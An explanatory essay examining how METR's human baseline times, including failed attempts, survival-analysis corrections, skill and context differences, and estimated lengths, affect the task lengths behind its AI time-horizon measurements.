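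A geometric mean also hides differences in how predictable tasks are. Suppose two tasks both take the median person an hour, but one is routine, with a σ of 0.3, and the other depends on spotting an obscure bug, with a σ of 1.2. METR would record both as one-hour tasks, although the first takes 63 minutes on average and the second about two hours. A single number for each task also can't show whether the second is harder for agents. The geometric mean of the successful times doesn't reflect how many people failed either, so when METR extended the method to other benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it also adjusted for human success rates where it had them.

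## Leaving out failed and abandoned attempts

METR leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths, including those in which the baseliner gave up. A task that one person finishes in three hours while three others give up is therefore given the same length as a task that all four finish in three hours. This practice, called conditioning on success, tends to make recorded lengths too short, most of all for long tasks.

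### Why METR counts only successes

METR's practical reason is cost. A fuller measurement would show, for each task, what share of qualified people finish within one hour, two hours and so on. Kwa and colleagues say that collecting enough baselines for this would be difficult. Measuring even one success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 attempts. At about $450 per attempt before bonuses, that would cost about $45,000 for one task and over $4 million for the 97 HCAST tasks. One of the paper's authors said METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, in a reply to the forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*.

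The other reason is that many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI models. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or an interruption, and reviewers saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their abilities. The pay scheme also rewarded people for making a quick guess or leaving early if they expected to earn more on another task, and the time someone spends before leaving for better-paid work is poor evidence of how long the task takes.

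That justifies ignoring only some failures. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that using only successes makes task lengths too short and so underestimates models, especially if people fail for reasons that also affect models. Their example is a task that requires guessing. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to narrow the answer to three possibilities, which is as far as the available information goes. A third of people guess correctly, and METR records a 20-minute task. An agent that reasons equally well also succeeds a third of the time, but it appears to be struggling with a task that takes people 20 minutes.

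METR expects the bias to be largest on longer tasks, where the baseliners' success rate is often below 50%. It is less confident in its length estimates for these tasks and thinks they may be too low. If so, METR may also be underestimating how fast models improve.

### How large the bias could be

Even if people quit at random, the recorded length is too short, because slower workers have more time to quit. Suppose half of the qualified people need two hours for a task, the other half need eight, and anyone still working has a 10% chance of quitting each hour. Then 81% of the two-hour group finish, compared with 43% of the eight-hour group. The geometric mean would be 4 hours if everyone finished, but it is 3.2 hours for the successful attempts alone.

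A time limit has a stronger effect because it removes all the slowest attempts. Suppose the logarithms of people's completion times have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and everyone who hasn't finished by time L stops. Let a be the distance from the mean to the limit, measured in standard deviations:

a = (ln L − μ)/σ

The share of people who finish is Φ(a), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a. To find the average log time of those people, let f(y) be the density of log times, which is φ((y − μ)/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Differentiating f gives:

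f′(y) = −(y − μ)f(y)/σ²

So (y − μ)f(y) equals −σ²f′(y), and its integral from minus infinity up to ln L is −σ²f(ln L), which is −σφ(a). This is the total deviation from μ among people who finish. Dividing by the share who finish gives their average deviation, so:

average log time of successes = μ − σφ(a)/Φ(a)

If the true median and the limit are both 8 hours and σ is 1, then a is 0. Half of the people finish, and φ(0)/Φ(0) is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.8. The recorded length is 8 × e^(−0.8), or about 3.6 hours. The table repeats the calculation for other tasks with the same limit and σ. It also shows how likely METR is to get at least one successful time from the typical four attempts.

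| True median time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Chance of at least one success in four attempts | Expected recorded length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | nearly 100% | 57 minutes |
| 2 hours | 92% | nearly 100% | 1.7 hours |
| 4 hours | 76% | nearly 100% | 2.6 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 94% | 3.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 24% | 67% | 4.4 hours |
| 32 hours | 8% | 29% | 5.1 hours |

The recorded length is close to the true median for short tasks but falls further below it as tasks get longer. From the top row to the bottom, the true median increases 32-fold, while the recorded length increases only about fivefold. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks with a true median of eight hours would get a time horizon of about 3.6 hours.

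*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a simpler example of the same problem. One task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours, with every time in that range equally likely, and another takes them anywhere from 1 to 100 hours, also with every time equally likely. If both tasks get baselined with an eight-hour limit, the successful times on both are spread evenly between one and eight hours, so both have a recorded length of about four hours, the geometric mean of those times. The true medians are 5.5 and 50.5 hours.

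A σ of 1 is larger than the 0.78 METR estimated for individual baselines, but METR used successful attempts, and removing the slowest people reduces the spread of the remaining times. In the eight-hour example, the successful log times have a standard deviation of only 0.6 even though σ is 1, so 1 is a plausible value for everyone who attempts a long task. With a σ of 0.78, the recorded length in that example would be 4.3 hours instead of 3.6.

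The eight-hour limit only approximates what METR did. The contributor describes the cut-off as mostly effective, with some nuance. Many people also quit long before eight hours, which could make the bias larger or smaller depending on who quit.

Noise in the data also causes an error in the opposite direction. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR points out that the lengths of most of its longest tasks are probably overestimates, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Tasks end up at the top of the range partly because someone was unusually slow or a researcher guessed too high. METR also lists accounting for baseliners' failures as a reasonable change that wasn't feasible at the time. Without an analysis that includes both effects, it isn't clear whether the recorded lengths of these tasks are too short or too long overall.

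### Using the abandoned attempts

If a baseliner gives up after four hours, METR knows only that they would have needed longer than that to finish. This is a *censored attempt*, one that ended before completion and so gives a lower limit on the completion time. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics for data of this kind, was originally used to study deaths and mechanical failures. Here the event is finishing the task, so a person "survives" for as long as they are still working.

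The simplest survival model assumes a constant hazard rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses this model for agents' failures and compares it to radioactive decay. Applied to people's completion times, the model assumes that someone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next minute no matter how long they have already worked. If the rate is λ per hour, the chance of still working after t hours is e^(−λt).

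Suppose two baseliners finish a task in 2 and 3 hours, and two others give up after 4 and 8 hours. Under this model, each success contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood and each abandoned attempt contributes e^(−λt), the chance of not having finished yet. Multiplying the four terms gives:

likelihood = λ² × e^(−17λ)

The 17 is the four people's combined hours of work. The likelihood is highest when λ is 2/17, or about 0.12 per hour. Half of the people would then finish within ln 2/λ, or 5.9 hours. The table compares this with two other ways of treating the same attempts.

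| Treatment | Result | What the number estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes | 2.4 hours | Typical time of the people who finished |
| Total time divided by the number of successes | 8.5 hours | Hours of work an employer pays for per completed task |
| Median of the censored exponential fit | 5.9 hours | Time in which half would finish if nobody gave up |

METR's method gives the lowest of these numbers. The 8.5 hours is also the mean of the fitted exponential distribution, so the last two rows differ only because one is a mean and the other a median. Using a different distribution changes the median only modestly. A log-normal distribution fitted to the same four attempts has a median of 5.6 hours if σ is 1 and 5.0 hours if σ is 0.78.

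In January 2026, METR acknowledged that survival analysis would increase the measured task lengths. It listed the treatment of failed baselines among several conventions that could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

The median completion time can sometimes be found without a survival model. If five people attempt a task under the same time limit and three finish, the third-fastest time is the median for all five, as long as the other two would have been slower. If fewer than half finish, the median is known only to be above the limit. This is usually the case on METR's longest tasks, so estimates for those tasks have to rely on assumptions about the people who stopped.

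### Why the reason for stopping matters

Survival analysis usually assumes that people who stop at a given moment would have needed as much additional time, on average, as those who continue. An eight-hour limit on every attempt satisfies this assumption. It may not hold for METR's baseliners, because they could leave whenever they liked and those who expected a long task had the most reason to leave.

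Suppose the two people who gave up in the example had realized the task would take them days and left after ten minutes each. The total time worked would fall from 17 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the median of the exponential fit would fall from 5.9 hours to 1.8. That is shorter than the 2.4 hours METR would record, although the task hasn't changed. The model treats a ten-minute attempt as almost no information, even though the person left because the task was long. Total time per success has the same problem, and would fall from 8.5 hours to 2.7.

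Attempts that fail for lack of skill can cause the opposite error. Someone who has never written code for graphics processors might work on such a task for eight hours and be no closer to finishing. In the survival model, this person counts as a slow worker who would eventually finish. If three such people joined the original four and each gave up after eight hours, the estimated median would rise from 5.9 hours to 14.2, even though a qualified person would need no more time than before.

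The correct treatment therefore depends on why each person stopped. In the original example, if only the person who left after eight hours lacked the skill, leaving out that attempt lowers the exponential median from 5.9 hours to 3.1. If only the person who left after four hours lacked it, leaving out that attempt lowers the median to 4.5 hours. If both lacked it, no correction is needed and METR's 2.4 hours is a reasonable answer.

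Kwa and colleagues don't report how many failures had each cause, and they say it is unclear how giving up affects the distribution of successful times. Reviewers could probably identify the cause of at least some failures from the screen recordings. In future baselines, METR could ask people why they stopped and how much longer they think they needed. Their answers would be rough, but using them would be more useful than treating all departures alike.

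### Dropping tasks that people fail

Human failures can also affect which tasks stay in the suite. For example, METR cut SWAA from 71 tasks to 66 by dropping those that more than one baseliner failed.

A filter like this can remove flawed questions, since a multiple-choice question that two out of four professionals get wrong may be ambiguous or have a wrong official answer. But it also removes sound questions that people find hard. As a result, every remaining task that METR timed four times has a human success rate of at least 75%, and every remaining task it timed three times has a rate of at least 67%.

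The filter is also fairly loose. With four attempts, a question that each person has a 50% chance of getting right would pass about 31% of the time. Any effect on recent models is probably small, because nearly all models since GPT-4 have succeeded on at least 97% of SWAA runs. It matters more for GPT-2, which succeeded on 40%, and GPT-3, which succeeded on 65%.

METR's rule that someone must have completed each longer task excludes impossible tasks and possible ones that nobody had the time or patience to finish. The remaining tasks with a successful baseline are a further selection. In the model above, a task with a true median of 32 hours has only a 29% chance of producing a successful time in four attempts. If one person happens to be fast enough, METR records a length of perhaps five hours. If nobody is, a researcher estimates the length and might well choose close to 30 hours. One person's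 luck could therefore greatly change the task's recorded length.

Selecting tasks by their results can distort other analyses too. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) uses repeated runs of the same tasks to study whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works through a task. Zhao shows that this method generally becomes biased if researchers drop tasks that all the other models solve or that none of them solve.

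### The baseliners' own time horizon

METR also fitted its time horizon curve to the baseliners' own successes and failures. The curve put their success rate at 50% for tasks about 1.5 hours long. Kwa and colleagues had expected close to eight hours, because a natural reading of the time horizon is that a person who has eight hours can complete eight-hour tasks.

They reject 1.5 hours as a measure of human ability because METR was trying to collect successful times, not to find out how often people succeed. Many failures seemed to result from the incentives. They also warn against comparing the number directly with the horizons of AI models. o3's horizon was already about 110 minutes, so a direct comparison would mean that models had overtaken skilled professionals.

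Measuring task length from successful attempts alone probably lowers the human horizon too, even if nobody quits early. In the model with an eight-hour limit and a σ of 1, people succeed half the time on tasks with a true median of eight hours. But the recorded length of those tasks is 3.6 hours, so METR's method would give people a time horizon of about 3.6 hours even if everyone was qualified and worked until the limit. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for roughly half of the gap between 8 hours and 1.5 hours. Early quitting, lack of skill and other problems would have to explain the rest.

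The rest of the human curve also looks odd. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* puts the baseliners' 50% horizon more precisely at 98 minutes and the slope of their curve at about 0.38 for each doubling of task length. These figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 8 minutes. It's hard to believe that professionals with five years of experience are that unreliable in their own field. Contractors deciding which tasks are worth their time could easily produce such a curve.

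*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* calculates that with a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For the baseliners, it is about a twelfth. Their success rate drops early and then declines slowly as tasks get longer. One explanation is that people who get past the start of a task become less and less likely to fail. An analysis cited by Zhao fitted a Weibull curve, in which a shape parameter below 1 means the risk of failure appears to fall during a task. The shape parameter was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models.

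Zhao shows that such a curve can't establish what happens within a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. In one simulation, each task had a constant risk of failure but the risk differed between tasks, and the fitted shape parameter was 0.53. Differences between tasks could also explain the baseliners' curve. If most people abandon some tasks after a quick look and finish others of the same recorded length, the combined curve will be flat even if nobody becomes more reliable as they work.

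### Comparing models and people directly

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human success rates despite these problems. METR's usual targets of 50% and 80% are the same for every task length and aren't based on how reliable people are. Like models, people succeed less often on longer tasks, so perhaps no person could achieve 50% success at every length. The post notes that METR's fitted human curve gives a success rate of only about 3% for month-long tasks. That figure seems to count all 730 hours in a month; for the 167 working hours that METR uses, the curve gives about 7%.

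The post proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's baseliners, which is the length at which their two success curves cross. In the notation of the time horizon formula, let h and β be the horizon and slope for the agent (A) and the baseliners (B). Setting the two success rates equal gives the crossing point t*:

t* = h_A × (h_A/h_B)^(β_B/(β_A − β_B))

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.58, compared with 98 minutes and about 0.39 for the baseliners. GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours, where the two curves cross, and less reliable on longer ones.

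An advantage of the comparison is that an error in a task's recorded length affects both curves, so it can't change which is higher on that task. If 12 of 20 people succeed at a task and an agent succeeds on 8 of 20 runs, the people are more reliable whether the task takes three hours or eight. The error does affect where the curves cross, because that point is still measured in METR's hours, and the post acknowledges that its metric inherits METR's underestimated lengths.

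But the crossing point is extremely sensitive to the slopes when they are close together. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of about 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the baseliners in the same calculation, and the post puts its crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or over 800,000 years. With the rounded slopes, the formula gives about 240 billion minutes, and raising Claude's slope to 0.41 reduces this to about 260 million. The post warns against taking the specific number seriously and concludes only that Claude had become better than METR's baseliners, on average, at every task length in the suite.

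It also tests what would happen if people with better incentives succeeded more often on the longest tasks. METR's fitted curve gives baseliners a 22% success rate at 16 hours. The post raises this to 50% or 80% by flattening the human curve without changing its intercept, then projects when models would exceed people at every task length. It made these projections before adding the result for Opus 4.5. Applying the same formula to the 80% case gives the 6 minutes in the last row.

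| Assumed human success rate at 16 hours | Crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 | Projected date for models to exceed people at every length |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's baseliners) | 444 billion minutes | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 35.9 minutes | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% | about 6 minutes | 16 April 2027 |

The projected dates differ by only a few months, which the post treats as a sign that the forecast is fairly robust. But the dates assume that the crossing point follows a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date, and the post cautions that its statistical support for this curve depends on which models it includes. The crossing points are more informative about the human data, because raising the human success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 50% changes Claude from better than people at tasks of every length to worse at those longer than about 36 minutes. It also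 puts Claude slightly behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose crossing point is 39.4 minutes. METR's baselines can't show which success rate is closer to the truth, since so many people had a financial reason to quit.

A commenter on the post objected that if Claude were better than people at tasks of every length, there should be independent evidence of its superhuman coding. The post's author replied that matching poorly motivated baseliners is not the same as outperforming well-motivated engineers, and that the result shows why METR needs better baselines. The commenter also suspected that Claude's long horizon came partly from surprisingly poor results on much shorter tasks.

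This is the more serious objection, because failures on easy tasks flatten an agent's curve, and a flatter curve can move the crossing point further out. The effect can be strong. In its March note, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper. With these figures and the baseliners' curve from the post, the crossing formula gives somewhat over 100 hours instead of millions of years, so the altered model scores far lower than the real one even though it is strictly better.

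The commenter also questioned whether the slopes were converging, since the ratio between models' 50% and 80% horizons showed no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The author replied that the trend was statistically significant for OpenAI's instruction-tuned models (p ≈ 0.04), but agreed that it was noisy and said it became significant across companies only with Opus 4.5.

Their last disagreement was about what a human success rate means on very long tasks. The commenter asked whether a person with a 50% chance of completing a year-long task would still be unable to do it after ten years. The author answered that it depends on why the task is long. People can reliably finish a long series of routine steps, but a task might also take a year because it requires proving a difficult theorem, which many capable people would never manage. A success rate measured under a time limit counts both people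 who needed more time and people who would never have finished as failures. Researchers can tell the two groups apart only by letting some of these people continue past the limit.

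## Whose time is measured: baseliners compared with other people

How long a task takes depends on who does it, mainly on how good they are at that kind of work and how much they already know about the project. METR's baseliners are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, but they know much less about the project than someone who works on it every day. Their times can therefore be too short as estimates for the average engineer and too long as estimates for someone who already knows the project.

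### Skill and context

*Skill* is ability that carries over from job to job, such as fluency in Python. *Context* is knowledge of a codebase or organization that insiders have but the task description does not provide. Kwa and colleagues give the example of fixing a bug in a software package. The package's maintainer may guess the cause from past bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. An equally skilled outsider has to work these things out.

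Skill can greatly affect completion time even when a task requires no context. In his interview with Filan, Rein described a task in which a person writes 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small data file. He guessed that an experienced data scientist would need a few minutes and someone more junior perhaps 15 to 30 minutes.

A simple formula shows how the two effects combine:

t = (w + c)/s

Here w is the time an insider of ordinary skill needs for the work itself, c is the time needed to acquire any missing context, which is zero for an insider, and s is the person's speed relative to ordinary skill. Suppose a task takes an ordinary insider 60 minutes, and an outsider of the same skill needs another 30 minutes to learn the codebase. An outsider who works 1.5 times as fast finishes in 90/1.5 = 60 minutes, the same as the insider, and nobody could tell from the recorded time that greater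 speed had offset the missing context.

Kwa and colleagues think that in their own data, baseliners' lack of context may lengthen the recorded times and their high skill may shorten them, but they don't estimate the size of either effect for the tasks in the suite. They designed those tasks to need little context, which should keep c small. They ran a separate study on real work to see what happens when c isn't small.

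### METR's pull-request study

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (written reports of bugs or requests for changes) from one of METR's internal repositories. METR staff had dealt with all five in their ordinary work, and the models had not seen the solutions in training. The repository appears to hold the code for METR's own time horizon analysis. Issue 1 was an error message from a program that couldn't save a chart because the folder for it didn't exist. Issue 8 consisted of little more than a statement that the bootstrapping did not reweight runs, which few people would understand unless they had written the code.

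One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so the researchers split it, bringing the total to six tasks. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took on the tasks and reported contractors' times for four of them. They also ran three models on every task, usually five times each.

Maintainers then scored the solutions by hand, as if they were reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). A solution got 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes to be acceptable, 0.75 if it was acceptable despite small flaws, and 1 if it was acceptable as it was.

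| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | Average score: GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part 1 | 235 min | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
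| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The low end is probably too low, because the contractor on Issue 8 spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes, while the maintainer's 20-minute solution scored 1.

The models did worse than the maintainers' times would suggest, but about as well as the contractors' times would. The clearest case is issue 11, which involved adding simple comments to ten Python files. It took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. No model completed it in about 30 runs, which is surprising for a five-minute task but roughly what one would expect from models of that period on a 93-minute task.

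The time horizon formula gives a rough check of this finding. On METR's main tasks, the three models had 50% horizons of about 9, 29 and 39 minutes. The table shows the average success rates predicted from those horizons for the four issues that have both times, assuming a slope of 0.6 per doubling for every model.

| Model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
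|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

Predictions based on the contractors' times are much closer to the average scores for all three models. These scores include partial marks, so they aren't quite success rates, but the gap between the two predictions is too wide for that to matter.

The evidence is limited to just four comparisons in one repository, apparently with one contractor attempt each, and one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task. Kwa and colleagues don't say how many contractors or maintainers took part. Running a model several times on the same issue doesn't make up for having so few issues. If o1 had failed every run of Issue 1, its average would have been 21% instead of 43%.

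The contractors and the models also had different difficulties. Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the codebase. Some had to look up DVC, a tool for managing data and rerunning analyses, or remind themselves how bootstrapping works. The models had this knowledge but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. Contractors' times may therefore have predicted the models' results partly by luck, and might predict them less well in a repository with more familiar tools.

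This also means that the gap isn't due only to context. Many outside engineers know DVC, so a contractor who has never heard of it lacks a skill, in the sense used here. An engineer who had used DVC for years but had never seen METR's code might have fixed Issue 1 in well under 81 minutes. METR could separate the two effects by timing such engineers, or by giving one contractor several issues from the same repository and measuring how quickly the times fall.

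Maintainers had a smaller advantage when they scored other people's work, taking an average of 3.5 minutes per solution, compared with 8 minutes for contractors. Their scores were also more consistent, with a correlation of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. A program scores HCAST tasks, so knowing what the organization would accept helps much less there than in ordinary work.

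### The times attached to SWE-bench Verified

Some benchmarks come with human times that assume more context than METR's baseliners have. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from large open-source projects such as Django, a web framework. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as a human-checked subset of an older benchmark. Annotators sorted the issues into four groups by how long they thought a fix would take: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, 1 to 4 hours, and over 4 hours. According to Epoch AI, 39% of the issues are in the shortest group, 52% are in the next, and three issues are in the longest.

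These labels are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. That is reasonable for comparing the fixes themselves, because someone who works on Django learns how it is organized once and then fixes many issues. It would be odd to count all of that learning time toward each fix. But the labels leave out the time an outsider has to spend learning the codebase, which is included in a baseliner's measured time.

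Kwa and colleagues checked the labels with seven baselines on six issues. Four of the issues were labeled as taking under 15 minutes, but baseliners finished only one of them in that time, taking 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two were labeled as taking 1 to 4 hours, and baseliners finished within that range, taking between 2 and 3 hours.

The same authors converted each group's label to a single number for time horizon calculations. For the shortest group they used 3.9 minutes, the geometric mean of 1 and 15 minutes. The geometric mean of the four measured times is 32.9 minutes, more than eight times as long. The choice of 3.9 minutes may explain part of that gap. If all the issues in the group would take an insider close to 15 minutes, the baseliners were only about 2.2 times slower.

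The check also can't show why the short issues took so long. Lack of context is a likely reason, but the annotators may instead have underestimated the time needed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require timing engineers who know the codebase, and METR timed only people who didn't.

The difference matters most for weaker models, because nearly all their successes are on easy issues. With the annotated times, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. The horizon for o1 was longer on SWE-bench Verified, at 51 minutes, than on METR's tasks, at 39 minutes.

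### Does missing context cost a fixed time?

In the pull-request study, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. They took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer on the four issues, and these differences vary much less than the ratios do. Perhaps outsiders needed about 80 minutes to get to know the code, regardless of the size of the job. If so, the ratio would be smaller for longer jobs.

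If outsiders and insiders are equally skilled, the formula gives the ratio of their times as:

(w + c)/w = 1 + c/w

If c is 80 minutes, outsiders would take 17 times as long on a five-minute issue and 5 times as long on a twenty-minute one, close to the ratios METR observed. On an eight-hour task, they would take only 1.17 times as long. The SWE-bench Verified check also fits this pattern, because the labels were far too low for short issues and about right for long ones.

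Four issues are too few to establish a fixed cost, especially since three of them took the maintainers five minutes each. Larger jobs may also involve more of the codebase, so that c grows with w. The first part of Issue 9, which took a maintainer almost four hours, would have been the most useful test, but there is no contractor time for it. A contractor would need about five and a quarter hours if the fixed cost is 80 minutes, but 20 to 70 hours if contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

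Whichever is right, neither number should be applied directly to HCAST. The issues came from a working codebase and nobody rewrote them, whereas METR wrote most HCAST instructions so that outsiders could follow them.

### The criticism that METR timed its own circle

In *Against the METR graph*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, Witkin argues that METR's human times are too poor to support any conclusion. He objects to who the baseliners were, how few there were, how METR paid them and how little they knew about their tasks. His factual claims mostly match METR's documents, but several of his conclusions don't follow from those claims.

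He quotes METR's statement in its HCAST paper that it found baseliners primarily through its employees' professional network. Kwa and colleagues don't describe how METR found people, but they report that most baseliners attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which is consistent with his account. Nothing in their paper suggests a random sample of engineers. METR also posted a recruitment notice for contractors, so some baseliners may not have come through personal contacts.

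But a sample from a network of elite technical workers should be faster than average, which would make the recorded times too short for a typical engineer. Witkin argues that they are too long. Both effects could be present, since an elite engineer may be slow outside their specialty, but Witkin doesn't weigh them against each other.

He reports that 140 engineers made 563 attempts, or about four each, and estimates around three successful baselines per task, which is about right. His remark that METR generalizes from "a few of your LinkedIn connections" is unfair to a pool of 140 people, but it fairly describes the data behind any single task.

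Witkin's account of the pay also matches METR's notice, and he is right that someone with little hope of winning the speed bonus earns more on a given task by going slower. But they earn less per hour, so going slower benefits them only if they have nothing else to do with the time. He also accepts that hourly pay would be less of a problem if the people METR wants to describe were paid that way, and freelance contractors often are.

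His main evidence that the times are too long is the 5- to 18-fold gap in the pull-request study. He says METR "quietly" ran this test, although Kwa and colleagues report the gap in the main text of their paper as well as the appendix. He also attributes the gap to expertise, when much of it probably came from the maintainers' knowledge of their own code. He leaves out the finding that the models' results matched the contractors' times, which suggests that those times were a reasonable measure of difficulty for the models, even if the contractors weren't representative of engineers in general.

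Witkin also predicts that specialists would complete long tasks much faster than METR's baseliners did, while times on the shortest tasks would change little, so the true range of task lengths is narrower than METR's. The limited evidence on context suggests the opposite pattern. In both the pull-request study and SWE-bench Verified, the proportional slowdown for outsiders was largest on short tasks. Witkin could still be right about skill, since a specialist might see at once how to do something that takes a generalist a day of experiments. Neither of METR's comparisons tested that possibility.

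He is also right that METR's published confidence intervals don't properly reflect uncertainty in the human times, but METR did not ignore the problem. Thomas Kwa and colleagues ran a separate analysis in which they multiplied each task length by a random factor drawn from the actual spread of baseline times. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, said this had minimal impact on the results. But the analysis tests only errors that are independent from task to task, so it wouldn't reveal whether METR's whole pool is unusually fast or slow.

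Witkin goes further and says that proper confidence intervals for the baselines would be impossible to calculate, partly because the same people did several tasks. But statisticians routinely handle repeated measurements, for example by resampling people instead of attempts. His objection to the sample itself still stands, because no interval can correct for recruiting the wrong people.

In one check related to skill, Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only baseliners whose abilities they were very confident in. They describe their results as largely robust to this change and the others they made. They chose these baseliners subjectively, and all of them came from METR's pool, so the check provides little evidence about engineers in general.

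METR did not comment on the article before it appeared. In the comments on Transformer, a reader objected that the graph clearly contains some information. The reader suggested that Witkin turn his criticisms into predictions, such as that people with different incentives would be faster, and ask METR or another group to test them. Witkin replied that the graph should not change anyone's mind at all, because it is too noisy to show how much or how fast AI is improving, though he accepted it as decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering.

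I don't think the evidence supports going that far.

The measured horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300. If the longer human times were 18 times too long, the horizon would still have risen about 180-fold. The criticism therefore weakens claims about what a particular horizon means much more than the claim that horizons have grown.

### What a two-hour task can mean

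On its measurements page, METR says that a two-hour task is best understood as one that someone with little or no context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could do in two hours. It adds that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals know much more about their everyday work than baseliners know about these tasks. METR and Witkin both expect baseliners to take longer than experts, but they disagree about whether this makes the measurement wrong, which depends on whose time it is supposed to describe.

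The same METR page defines task length by "human expert completion time", and a reader who stops there could easily picture an experienced employee working on their own project. The explanation about new hires comes further down, in the answers to common questions.

New hires can ask a colleague where something is or what an instruction means, while a baseliner has only the task materials and the internet. A freelancer who receives a written specification and no further help is closer than a new hire to the people METR timed.

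Kwa also writes in his January note for METR that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners, but he gives no figure for the difference. These employees matter for forecasts of AI research because they do the work that AI would have to take over. Their high skill and their familiarity with their own code both make them faster than a baseliner.

The table shows what a recorded length of two hours might mean for different people. Only the first row follows from METR's definition.

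| Who does the task | Likely time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled contractor without context | About 2 hours | Typical successful baseline |
| One of the fastest tenth of successful baseliners | 44 minutes or less | METR's estimate of 0.78 for the spread of log times |
| An insider, on a task that needs little context | Not much under 2 hours | The aim of HCAST's design |
| An insider, on work like the pull requests | About 40 minutes | A fixed cost of 80 minutes for missing context |
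| A top engineer at an AI company | Under 2 hours | Kwa's judgement, with no measurement |
| An average software engineer | Perhaps over 2 hours | Baseliners' probable advantage in skill, with no measurement |

The 44 minutes reflects more than skill, since luck and how well METR matched people to tasks also affect the spread between baseliners. The 40 minutes depends on the four issues in the pull-request study. If outsiders instead took a constant 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, an insider would need only 7 to 24 minutes.

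The reference group also changes with task length on METR's scale. METR's own employees supplied the times for tasks of up to 30 seconds, and outside contractors supplied most of the longer ones. Any difference in context between the two groups probably matters little, since a short task such as identifying which file contains a password requires none.

For an employer, using an agent with a two-hour horizon is best compared to handing a self-contained job to a capable freelancer. The employer can't assume the agent could take over jobs that take the maintainer of the company's main product two hours, because some of those jobs would take a freelancer a day.

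Context may matter less on very long tasks, because someone who works on a project for a month learns the context along the way, and the first few days of learning are a small part of the total. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees begin to finish their onboarding around then, so an AI that could do month-long tasks might acquire context much as an employee does. Differences in skill still matter, since an engineer who works twice as fast as the baseliner takes half the time whether the task is two hours or a month long.

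## Task lengths set by estimate instead of timing

When METR has no usable timing of a person successfully completing a task, a researcher estimates how long a person would need, based on judgement or informal test runs. METR uses these *estimated task lengths* for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, including most of the long tasks that matter most for the strongest models.

### Where the estimates come from

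METR says a task may have no timing either because nobody attempted it as a baseline or because everyone who did failed. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR also uses an expert's estimate when it considers the timings invalid, for example because too few attempts succeeded.

A researcher may consult an expert when estimating a task's length. Kwa and colleagues also mention using baseliners' times on similar tasks and quality-assurance (QA) runs, in which someone works through a task to check it. For example, one HCAST family calls for crossword puzzles of different sizes. If METR had timed people on a 3×3 puzzle but not a 5×5 one, a researcher could scale up the 3×3 time to estimate the 5×5 time. Any error in the 3×3 time would then affect both lengths.

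A QA run gives a real completion time, but not under strict baseline conditions. An employee who knows METR's tasks well might finish faster than a baseliner, and a tester who stops to write up faults might take longer.

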